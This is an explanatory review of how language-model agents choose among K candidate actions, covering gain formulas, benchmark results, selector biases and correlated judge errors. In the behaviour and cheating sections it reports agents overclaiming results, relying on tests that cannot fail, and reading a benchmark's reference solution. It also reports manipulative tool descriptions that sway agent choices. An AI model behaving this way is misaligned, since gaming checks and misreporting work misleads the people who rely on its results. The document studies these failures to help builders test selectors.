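Actions are often better or worse by degrees, so it also helps to have an estimate that doesn't divide them into acceptable and unacceptable. The idealised case described earlier, in which quality and scores are both normally distributed, provides one. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of quality in a state, $r$ the within-state correlation, and $m_K$ the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected gain over a random pick is then

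$\text{gain} = r\,\sigma\,m_K$

For two draws, $m_2$ is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.56. The table gives the gain in standard deviations of quality. Landesberg found the two correlations on chat responses, 0.27 for GPT-5 and 0.70 for GPT-5.2, the second on a smaller sample.

| K | Perfect selector ($m_K$) | r = 0.7 | r = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
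| 16 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 0.48 |

When a selector with r = 0.7 chooses from eight candidates, its pick is on average as good as a proposal that beats 84% of the generator's output. A selector with r = 0.27 gains about as much from eight candidates as the first gains from two. It would need several thousand candidates to match the first selector's result with eight.

Each doubling of K adds less than the one before. The gain also depends on $\sigma$, so even a perfect selector gives no improvement when all the candidates are equally good.

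In this model, recovery is $r$ at every K, but the gap between the selector's pick and the best candidate, $(1-r)\,\sigma\,m_K$, grows with K. The selector's picks can therefore get better as K grows, even though it misses the best candidate more often and by a wider margin.

The condition for improvement that Bhandari and colleagues prove, described earlier, doesn't require normal distributions. They also split it into two parts. In each state $s$, let $g_K(s)$ be how much better the best of K candidates is, on average, than a typical proposal. Let $\epsilon_K(s)$ be how much worse the selector's pick is than the best candidate. If $J$ is an agent's expected discounted reward over a whole task and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, then

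$J(\text{best-of-K}) - J(\text{plain}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g_K(s) - \epsilon_K(s)\big]$

where the average is again over the states that the best-of-K agent visits. In plain words, selection helps if the generator's best candidate beats a typical one by more than the selector's pick falls short of the best. For example, suppose a typical proposal leads to success 40% of the time, the best of four 60% and the selector's pick 55%. The possible gain is 20 points and the selector loses 5 of them, so it still improves the agent. Raising K helps only while the possible gain grows faster than the selector's loss.

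### When more candidates make the choice worse

The normal model implies that extra candidates always help a selector whose scores have any positive correlation with quality. The model assumes that scores are equally informative at every level, but this may not hold for the highest scores, which are the ones the selector chooses from.

Suppose that 1% of the generator's proposals are disastrous but look excellent, so the selector always prefers them. Each costs ten standard deviations of quality. The other 99% behave as in the normal model. The expected results, compared with an average ordinary proposal, are:

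| K | Chance of executing a disastrous action | Result with r = 0.7 | Result with r = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 2.0% | +0.19 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 3.9% | +0.30 | −0.13 |
| 8 | 7.7% | +0.15 | −0.42 |

The better selector does best with four candidates and the weaker one with two. With four or more, the agent performs worse with the weaker selector than with no selection. The chance of drawing at least one disastrous action grows almost in proportion to K, while the benefit of ordinary selection grows much more slowly.

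This is a simple case of over-optimisation, in which selecting more strongly for a high score stops improving what the score is meant to measure. Bhandari and colleagues cite *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) on how selection can exploit an imperfect scoring model. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025) and *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) on the limits and failures of drawing more samples.

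The data-merging task described earlier, in which Kimi-K3 picked a script that ran immediately but used the wrong labels, may be a real example. Only one of the eight candidates had that fault, and six used the right labels. The plain agent passed the task in all four runs. Drawing eight candidates made the set more likely to include such a script.

A builder can look for this problem in saved candidate sets without running the agent again. If the selector scores each candidate separately, one set of $n$ scored candidates shows what the selector would have picked from every smaller set. In a random subset of size K, the candidate with the $j$-th highest score comes first with probability

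$\binom{n-j}{K-1} \Big/ \binom{n}{K}$

Suppose eight candidates are ranked by score, and the first is bad, the next four are acceptable and the last three are bad. If the selector takes the top-scored candidate from a random subset of the eight, it would choose an acceptable action 50% of the time with one candidate, 64% with two, 50% with four and never with all eight. If the average over many sets rises and then falls like this, the builder should reduce K or repair the selector. A listwise selector has to run again on each smaller set, because its choice may depend on which other candidates are in the set.

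### Four and eight candidates with weak and strong selectors

In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, doubling K from four to eight helped the strongest selector most. The generator was always TMAX-9B, which succeeded in 50.00% of runs without selection:

| Selector | Format | K = 4 | K = 8 | Additional successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMAX-9B | Listwise | 49.32% | 51.02% | 5 |
| TMAX-9B | Pairwise | 54.42% | 54.76% | 1 |
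| TMAX-9B, trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements | Pairwise | 55.44% | 57.14% | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Listwise | 64.63% | 68.03% | 10 |

No single increase in the table is large enough to rule out chance, but the overall pattern fits the normal model. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 43 successful runs when the generator produced four candidates instead of one, and ten more when it produced eight. The first increase therefore accounts for 81% of the total gain, while the normal model predicts 72%. The small model's listwise choices stayed close to the plain agent's result at both sizes, so the extra candidates helped it little.

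GPT-5.6 Sol did better with four candidates than any version of the small selector did with eight. A builder who can afford more candidates or a better selector, but not both, should therefore try the better selector first.

For untrained pairwise selection, K = 4 seems the better choice, since eight candidates required about four times as many comparisons and added only one success. The trained selector gained more from the larger set. The share of tasks it solved at least once in three runs rose from 70.41% to 75.51%, compared with 69.39% for the plain agent.

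A larger K also slows each step, even if the generator draws all the candidates in parallel. The program has to wait for the longest response, and the longest of eight tends to be longer than the longest of four.

### Two generators and two selectors

Bhandari and colleagues tested larger models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with four attempts per task. The generators were K2-Horizon (375 billion parameters) and Qwen3.6-35B. The selectors were Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, both stronger than either generator. At every turn, the selector compared all the candidates in one prompt, with instructions to choose the action most likely to make genuine progress and to mark down repeats of failed commands and premature claims that the task was finished.

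With two candidates, the results were very similar to the plain agent's. The results with four and eight were:

| Generator | Selector | K | Success | Turns per attempt | Output tokens, relative to the plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | None | 1 | 73.3% | 69.5 | 1.0 |
| K2-Horizon | Kimi-K3 | 4 | 78.1% | 41.0 | 3.6 |
| K2-Horizon | Kimi-K3 | 8 | 77.2% | 33.9 | 5.6 |
| K2-Horizon | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4 | 77.8% | 41.2 | 3.9 |
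| K2-Horizon | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8 | 76.1% | 36.8 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | None | 1 | 47.5% | 64.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Kimi-K3 | 4 | 53.1% | 40.5 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Kimi-K3 | 8 | 58.1% | 34.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4 | 52.5% | 40.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8 | 52.2% | 34.3 | 8.7 |

All four pairs of models improved by about five points with four candidates. Averaged over the two selectors, going from four candidates to eight raised success from 52.8% to 55.2% with Qwen3.6-35B but lowered it from 77.9% to 76.7% with K2-Horizon. The increase came entirely from the pair of Qwen3.6-35B and Kimi-K3, which succeeded in 18 more attempts out of 356. The other three pairs each succeeded in one to six fewer attempts, which is well within chance variation. These results are better evidence that the gains level off than that eight candidates do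 harm.

The lack of a visible gain at K = 2 is also compatible with the normal model. If task success rose in proportion to the expected gain, the best pair's improvement of nearly 11 points at K = 8 would imply a gain of about four points at K = 2, and the other pairs would gain about two. Gains that small are hard to detect with 356 attempts.

### Why one generator stopped improving

The way the attempts ended suggests why K2-Horizon got no further benefit from eight candidates. The figures are averages over the two selectors:

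| Generator | K | Success | Wrong submission | Out of context | Out of time | Technical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 20.2% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 19.5% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 20.9% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 47.5% | 44.9% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 52.8% | 38.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
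| Qwen3.6-35B | 8 | 55.2% | 34.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

An attempt runs out of context when its history or a response becomes too long for the model. At K = 4, K2-Horizon improved mainly because fewer attempts ran out of context. It submitted wrong work almost as often as before. At K = 8, hardly any context failures remained, and a few more attempts ran out of time. Qwen3.6-35B started with far more wrong submissions than K2-Horizon, and selection reduced them at both K = 4 and K = 8.

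A selector can help an agent that investigates for too long. In one task, K2-Horizon had to write a C program that does the same thing as a compiled one. In four runs, the plain agent never wrote the required file, and one of these runs ran out of context at turn 170. In the run with selection, the agent had worked out the algorithm by turn 47, but six of the eight candidates for its next action would have continued analysing the compiled program and another would have checked whether Python was installed. Kimi-K3 picked the remaining candidate, which drafted the program, and the agent passed the task after 84 turns. A random four of those eight candidates would have included the draft only half the time.

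In another task, Qwen3.6-35B had to divide a dataset so that no directory contained more than 30 items. Three of the four plain runs put 330 files in one directory and failed. With eight candidates, two of the proposals at turn 5 contained the necessary script, but one of these scripts would have put 31 items in the top directory. Kimi-K3 detected this and picked the other proposal, and the attempt passed. Bhandari and colleagues hand-picked both cases, as they did the OCaml example.

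### Changes in how the agents work

The attempts took fewer turns partly because the selectors favoured candidates that chained several shell commands, so the agent did more in each turn. The selectors also rejected many malformed commands and, with Qwen3.6-35B, many repeats of earlier commands.

To study whole attempts, Bhandari and colleagues took 36 tasks that the plain K2-Horizon agent had failed at least once. A language model then checked 360 attempts by both generators for 28 kinds of bad behaviour, without being told which attempts had passed. The share of attempts with each of these behaviours was:

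| Behaviour | K2-Horizon, K = 1 / 4 / 8 | Qwen3.6-35B, K = 1 / 4 / 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a failed action at least three times | 24% / 10% / 8% | 42% / 26% / 24% |
| Retries without diagnosing the failure | 17% / 6% / 6% | 44% / 22% / 22% |
| Tests its work too little | 11% / 13% / 7% | 49% / 30% / 30% |
| Relies on tests that cannot fail | 18% / 18% / 23% | 58% / 44% / 41% |
| Claims more than its checks showed | 28% / 31% / 30% | 69% / 56% / 50% |

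Nearly all of the improvement in these behaviours had appeared by K = 4. Both generators repeated themselves less, but only Qwen3.6-35B clearly got better at testing its work. The average number of bad behaviours in a failed attempt fell from 3.9 to 2.7 with K2-Horizon and from 8.9 to 6.8 with Qwen3.6-35B, so the improvement isn't just a result of more attempts passing.

A version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the two selectors, judged the attempts, so it may have approved of the selected actions partly because it would have made the same choices. The decline in repetition is the best supported of these findings because a separate, rule-based count of repeated commands also shows it for Qwen3.6-35B.

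The researchers also checked whether the selectors encouraged cheating, such as editing the tests or copying a published solution. A selector that rewards apparent progress might prefer such shortcuts, and a larger K would offer it more of them. Another model call reviewed all 2,300 successful attempts and flagged 17 as cheating: four from the plain agents, nine from agents with four candidates per choice and four from agents with eight. In one case, the selector repeatedly picked commands that downloaded the benchmark's files and read the reference solution. Cheating did not become more common with selection or with a larger K, so the study shows no sign of this kind of over-optimisation up to eight candidates.

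### What the extra candidates cost

With K2-Horizon and Kimi-K3, doubling K from four to eight raised total output by about half. The generator's output grew from 196,000 to 334,000 tokens per attempt, while the selector's grew only from 67,000 to 69,000, because it wrote more at each turn but there were fewer turns. These figures count only the tokens the models wrote. The selector also has to read the history and all the candidates at every turn, which adds to the cost.

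Those 67,000 tokens are nearly as many as the 72,000 that the plain K2-Horizon agent wrote in a whole attempt. According to public results with another harness, Kimi-K3 solves about 88% of these tasks when it acts as the agent. A builder who can afford to have Kimi-K3 choose at every turn should first check whether letting it do the whole task would be cheaper and better. Selection makes more sense if the strong model is only allowed to advise, or if a cheap selector provides most of the benefit. Bhandari and colleagues regard their method as more a thought experiment than a practical approach, and suggest trying it at only a few turns.

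### Lists of dozens or hundreds

Candidate lists are much longer when they come from a catalogue than when they come from a generator. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization*, Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026) had language models choose which material to test next from pools of 81 to 921 materials. The model received a list of the materials tested so far, their results and the untested candidates, and picked one candidate by its number. The program looked up that material's result in an existing dataset and gave it to the model. This continued until the model found the best material in the pool.

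The researchers compared two ways of presenting the pool. In whole-pool selection, the model saw every remaining candidate in one shuffled list. In the tournament, the program divided the candidates into random batches of 20, the model picked a winner from each, and the winners went into new batches until one remained. For a pool of 921, the tournament takes about 50 model calls per choice instead of one.

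The table gives the average number of tests needed to find the best material, over 25 starting points. Lower is better, and each cell gives whole-pool selection first, then the tournament:

| Selector | Kerr rotation (921) | Coercivity (921) | Steel strength (312) | Electrostrain (81) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 / 13 | 210 / 390 | 44 / 78 | 14 / 15 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 / 14 | 195 / 469 | 48 / 65 | 19 / 18 |
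| Qwen3.5-35B | 46 / 22 | 290 / 380 | 50 / 53 | 28 / 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 111 / 17 | 236 / 242 | 88 / 33 | 14 / 12 |
| Random choice | 462 | 448 | 159 | 40 |
| Statistical method | 8 | 92 | 43 | 18 |

When the models chose from the whole pool of several hundred options, they beat random choice in every case. But a standard statistical method, which predicts each material's result and the uncertainty of that prediction, did better than the models on three of the four tasks.

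Shorter lists gave mixed results. On Kerr rotation, a magneto-optical property, the tournament roughly halved the number of tests for three models and cut it by 85% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On coercivity, a magnet's resistance to demagnetisation, the tournament was worse for all four models. With Qwen3.5-27B, it took slightly longer than random choice.

A possible explanation, which Demir and colleagues did not test, is that a tournament applies the model's preferences more strictly. In a long list, the model may overlook candidates it would favour, so its choices are partly random. In a tournament, it considers every candidate as part of a short list, and the winner has to match its preferences in several rounds. This helps if the preferences are right and hurts if they are wrong. The coercivity results of Qwen3.5-27B fit this explanation. Its tournament runs were slow and also unusually similar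 to one another, as one would expect if the model kept making the same mistake.

Some models also ignored much of the list. On the steel task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost never picked a candidate beyond the first 100 positions when it saw the whole pool. The program shuffled the list each time, so good candidates could still appear near the top, but the model was effectively choosing from about a third of the pool. This may be why short lists helped it so much.

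Unlike an agent choosing an action, the model in these tests could try again after a poor pick, with more information than before. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning modes, which might have helped the models handle long lists. Still, switching from one prompt to a tournament helped on one property of a set of alloys and hurt on another, so a builder making that switch should test it on the actual task.

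When an agent shops or searches, it may also have to find the options and decide which to investigate. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source environment for studying markets in which agents deal with one another, separates these stages. In the "perfect search" condition, the agent receives every business with a matching menu. In the "lexical search" condition, the agent writes its own query and gets the results in pages of ten. In both conditions, the agent decides which businesses to contact and learns further details only through conversation. An ideal baseline contacts every matching business and picks the cheapest one that meets the customer's needs.

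Comparing the agent's results in the two search conditions shows how much it loses by missing suitable businesses. Comparing perfect search with the ideal baseline shows how much it loses by contacting too few businesses or choosing badly among them. An agent that receives a list of 100 businesses and contacts three has detailed information about only three options, so the length of the list overstates K. Adding another hundred businesses may not change the result.

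## What sways the choice besides the merit of the action

A selector's choice can depend on features unrelated to what an action does, such as its place in the list or how confident its description sounds. Researchers detect such an influence by changing only that feature and checking whether the choice changes. Most of these experiments used answers, tools or products instead of shell commands, so they are a better guide to what a builder should test than to how large the effects will be.

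### Position in the list

A program lists the generator's K samples in an arbitrary order, so a candidate's position is never a good reason to pick it, but position still affects which candidate models choose. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models choose among tools, traces this finding to earlier work on multiple-choice questions, including a 2024 paper by Zheng and colleagues.

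The simplest test is to offer a model identical options. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 two copies of the same tool. The model called the first copy correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

Blankenstein and colleagues used groups of five tools that do the same job, and showed each list in five rotations so that every tool appeared once in every position. If $P_i$ is the share of picks that fall on position $i$, their measure of position bias is

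$\delta_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$

Position bias here is the share of picks that would have to move for every position to be picked equally often. With five tools, it can range from 0 to 0.8. It was 0.17 for Qwen3-235B, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Position mattered most when the model had no strong preference among the tools, which is also when it does the least harm.

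Position can outweigh real differences too. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges, and estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Their estimates imply the following for eight identical products, each of which would get 12.5% of the picks if position did not matter:

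| Model | Most favoured position | Share | Least favoured position | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 as the shopper, a product that moved from the bottom row to the top could cost about twice as much without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it could cost only 17% more.

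Order has a much smaller effect on some newer models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) had 21 models compare pairs of chat answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen3-8B.

Low order bias on one task doesn't guarantee low order bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from 50% in that study, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs of summaries for which the same model's verdict depended on the order. The model chose the second summary in 794 of these pairs and the first in one.

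Telling the model to ignore position does little. When Allouah and colleagues tried it, options at the top of the page kept their advantage. The effect also persisted when they replaced the web page with a plain text list, so the page layout did not cause it. A builder also can't measure the bias once and correct for it permanently. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

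### A rotation test with four candidates

A more reliable approach is to show the selector the same candidates in several orders. With four candidates, four rotations put each action in each slot once. The table shows three ways a selector might respond:

| Order shown | Follows the action | Follows the slot | Depends on order in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D | D (slot 4) | A (slot 1) | A (slot 1) |
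| B C D A | D (slot 3) | B (slot 1) | C (slot 2) |
| C D A B | D (slot 2) | C (slot 1) | A (slot 3) |
| D A B C | D (slot 1) | D (slot 1) | C (slot 4) |

The last column shows why the builder has to check which action is chosen as well as which slot. This selector picks each slot once, so it has no position bias by the measure above, yet its choice flips between A and C as the order changes. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, a study of recommender systems, Bito, Ren and He (2026) found that evening out how often each position wins does not by itself make a ranking independent of the order.

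Real selectors mix these patterns. Suppose a builder runs the test on 100 candidate sets, and 160 of the 400 picks fall on slot 1 and 80 on each of the others. Picks that follow the action are spread evenly over the slots, because the rotation moves each action through all of them. If the selector shows only the first two patterns, 320 picks (80 per slot, or 80% of the total) follow the action and the remaining 80 (20%) follow the slot. The preferred action is in slot 1 for a quarter of those 80, so the selector picks its preferred action 85% of the time.

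The program can now execute whichever action wins most often across the four rotations. How much this helps depends on where the slot-driven picks occur:

- If they occur at random, one prompt in five, the preferred action wins 99% of the time.
- If they all come from 20 sets in which the selector always takes slot 1, each of those sets ends in a four-way tie. Breaking the ties at random leaves the figure at 85%.

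The builder can still use the ties to find where the selector has no stable preference and a stronger model might be worth calling. In both cases, the preferred action may still be bad, because rotation removes only the effect of order.

Rotation multiplies the number of selector calls by K. The calls can run in parallel, but each must read the whole history. For the small model that Kang and colleagues tested, eight rotations of the listwise prompt would raise the selector's output from about 600 tokens per run to about 4,800, which is still less than pointwise or pairwise selection produced. *Hearing the Order* (2025) describes averaging over rotations or over all possible orders as established remedies, but eight candidates have 40,320 possible orders.

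Methods that use less compute are less effective. Shuffling the candidates once, as Kang and colleagues do, stops any candidate from having a lasting advantage, but the selector in the example above would still miss its preferred action 15% of the time. Asking again in the same order doesn't correct the bias. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B had the largest position biases, yet gave highly repeatable verdicts. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a puzzle-solving system and acknowledges that it has this weakness, because its judge runs three times but always sees the candidates in the same order.

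*Verify by Doing* (2026) describes a selector that compares two candidates in both orders and chooses the lower-numbered one if the verdicts disagree. In one marketing task, an early version of the selector changed its verdict with the order, so it defaulted to the lower-numbered candidate, which failed. An improved version checked the final reply against the task's requirements and picked the successful candidate in both orders.

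### The candidate's label

Listwise prompts usually label the candidates with letters or numbers. If the first candidate is always "A", a preference for the letter can't be distinguished from a preference for the first position. The tools in Faghih and colleagues' tests had names ending in 1 and 2, so part of GPT-4.1's preference for the first copy may have been a preference for its name.

To separate the effects of order and labels, the builder has to vary them independently, as *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) does with job applicants. With four candidates, four rotations of the order and four of the letters make 16 prompts. This is worth doing to diagnose a selector but not at every step of an agent's work. Assigning letters at random in each prompt prevents any action from consistently benefiting from its letter.

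Scoring candidates one at a time removes the effect of their order, but the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores, as it often does, may have its own effect. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats the list of scores as a multiple-choice question and rotates it so that each score appears equally often in each position.

### Length and confident wording

A selector may also prefer a candidate because it is longer or sounds more certain. To isolate this, Faghih and colleagues gave models two tools that differed only in a sentence added to one description. They ran 258 requests in both orders, so position could not favour either version. The table shows how often each model correctly called the edited tool, then the original:

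| Added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective function, call it whenever possible | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| Actively maintained | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| Developed by Google | 66.7% / 46.5% | 37.4% / 37.6% |
| Trusted by over 100,000 users | 57.9% / 45.0% | 38.2% / 37.8% |
| An example of how to use it | 47.3% / 41.9% | 46.7% / 29.3% |

Lengthening a tool's description had a much smaller effect on the choice than adding an assertive claim to it. Ten models, most of them small, correctly called the tool with the lengthened description in 48.1% of test cases and the original in 39.0%. When the description had an assertive claim instead, they correctly called that tool in 81.8% of cases and the original in 7.3%.

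Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and preference in chat answers. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 models. They contrast this with large effects reported in 2023. But they didn't change the length of any answer, so their result is weaker evidence than an experiment would give. If longer answers tend to be better, even an unbiased judge should show some positive correlation.

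Persuasive wording is less common in an agent's commands than in tool descriptions, but it can appear in comments, printed messages such as "all tests passed", and claims that the task is finished. A builder can remove comments before the selector sees the commands, but this risks losing useful information. Both terminal studies withhold the generator's reasoning, which also keeps the selector from seeing its confident prose.

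### Telling a bias from a sound preference

Unlike position, length can be a sensible reason to favour a command, since a longer command may do more work. Bhandari and colleagues' selectors favoured chained commands, and the agents did better. That result is consistent with a sound preference, but the selectors may also have been biased towards length.

Counting how often the selector picks the longer command can't settle the question. In this invented example, a builder has 100 pairs of commands and has executed both to find out which is better. The longer one is better in 70 pairs. Both selectors pick the longer command 70 times:

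| Selector | Picks the longer command when it is better (70 pairs) | Picks it when it is worse (30 pairs) | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges only merit | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Picks by length, ignoring merit | 49 | 21 | 58 |

In 30 of the pairs, the shorter command is better. If a selector makes many more mistakes on these pairs than on the others, length, or something correlated with it, is probably influencing the selector's choices.

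A second test changes a command's length without changing its effect. The builder adds comments or replaces short flags with their long equivalents, then runs the selector again. If the longer version is chosen more often, length is affecting the choice. Replacing a command with a longer one that does more work is not a fair test, because its merit changes too.

A selector that fails the padding test may still be making good use of limited information. If it can't tell which command is better, always picking the longer one is right in 70 of the 100 pairs, while picking at random would be right in about 50. But this stops working if a new generator writes long commands that do nothing extra, so a builder who changes the generator should repeat the test.

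In their tool experiments, Blankenstein and colleagues count any uneven choice among equivalent tools as bias, but some uneven choices may be reasonable. One weather tool remained underused even after they applied their remedy, and they suggest that the model may have had trouble calling it correctly, which would be a good reason to avoid it.

### A model's preference for its own outputs

Self-preference is the tendency of a judge to favour its own output over equally good output from another model. It matters most when candidates come from several models and one of those models is also the selector. In ordinary self-selection, every candidate comes from the same model, so a preference for its own work can't favour one over another, though a preference for text typical of its output could. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research linking self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how predictable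 a text is to a model.

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so this preference alone does not show bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with reference judgements of their quality, and counts only the excess as bias.

A judge may accept its own wrong answer just because the question is too hard for it, so its raw rate of voting for itself can greatly overstate its self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) accounts for this by comparing how often the judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer to the same question from a similarly capable model. If the figures were 45% and 40%, for example, only the 5-point difference would be self-preference.

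Removing model names from the prompt and rewriting all candidates in one format may reduce preferences based on authorship or style, but neither corrects an error that the generator and selector share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how shared errors can look like favouritism. A judge model marks another model's wrong answer as correct if the judge would have given the same answer itself, so it overrates models weaker than itself. In some cases, judges also greatly overrated models from their own provider.

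A selector from another model family also avoids direct self-preference, though it may still favour models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* tests for this by having judges score only other models' outputs, some of them from the same family as the judge.

### Descriptions written by parties who want to be chosen

When an agent picks a tool or product, the text it reads often comes from someone who profits from the choice. That person can easily gain an advantage by editing the text. When Faghih and colleagues combined several such edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tool more than 11 times as often as the original.

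Blankenstein and colleagues tested whether models favor some real tools over others that do the same job. After they rotated the order of the tools to balance out the effect of position, between 25% and 37% of picks would still have had to move to another tool for all the tools to be picked equally often. Tools whose descriptions closely matched the user's request tended to win, but the measured features explained less than 40% of the variation. Scrambling the descriptions and parameters changed Gemini's choices so much that 45% of its picks would have had to move to restore the original distribution. Changing only the names had a smaller and less consistent effect.

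Prior exposure to a tool also affected the choice. After further training on about 3.5 million tokens full of one tool's documentation, Qwen3-8B picked that tool 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6%. An agent can therefore favour a tool even if its current description contains no persuasion.

In the mock shop, Allouah and colleagues had a second model use sales data to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. They ran the same 200 trials before and after the rewrite. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the shopper, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. Some of these shifts in share may be reasonable responses to clearer information.

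Badges also changed the choices. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, an "Overall Pick" badge raised that chance to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8% and 9%. The researchers assigned the badges at random, so they contained no information about quality. On a real site, badges might indicate quality, so trusting them could be sound.

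Telling the agent what matters helps. When Allouah and colleagues told it to ignore position and prioritise price, it became more sensitive to price and the badge lost much of its effect. A builder can also take prices, ratings and error rates from a source the seller doesn't control, and leave promotional text out of the prompt.

Blankenstein and colleagues propose a stronger remedy for interchangeable tools. A small model, Qwen3-14B, first lists the tools that can do the job, and the program picks one of them at random. Almost every tool the model listed was suitable (99.6% precision), but it missed 11% of the suitable tools. The method makes the choice fairer to providers but is less suited to choosing an agent's next command, because the acceptable commands may differ greatly in merit and a random pick would ignore that.

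### Errors that judges share

A builder might hope to cancel out one selector's biases by adding a second. This works only if the two make different mistakes. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the effective number of independent judges is

$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average error of $k$ correlated judges has the same variance as the average error of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent judges. As $k$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\bar\phi$, so at a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is no more accurate than two independent judges.

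*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how much the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 overlapped when they chose the better of two responses. Each model was right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and two would be equivalent to 1.3. When one of two such judges is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. When the two agree, they are wrong about 5% of the time, compared with less than 1% for independent judges.

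Errors were about as correlated between models from different providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Some of this correlation could come from questions that are hard for every model, but adjusting for difficulty barely changed the result on this benchmark.

Frontier models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models (a correlation of only 0.07), but the small models were right only 66% of the time. A vote among six frontier and five small models was right in 91.5% of cases, slightly below the 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

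*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same problem in a larger panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, and their votes were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. On 1,000 items, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but identifying that member in advance requires labelled examples. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, though answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, and the sentences are often ambiguous.

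Even a different kind of judge may make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They collected its most confident errors on rating tasks and gave the same items to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if the models' errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may reflect conventions that the human raters followed but the written criteria left out. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to one of the other models saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

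Judges can share biases as well as factual errors. Most of the models Blankenstein and colleagues tested favoured the same tools, even though they came from different companies. Builders who use two selectors should show them the candidates in different orders, so that a shared preference for the first slot doesn't produce false agreement. They can also run both on the same labelled candidate sets before paying for the second. If the second is usually wrong when the first is, the money is probably better spent on a stronger selector.

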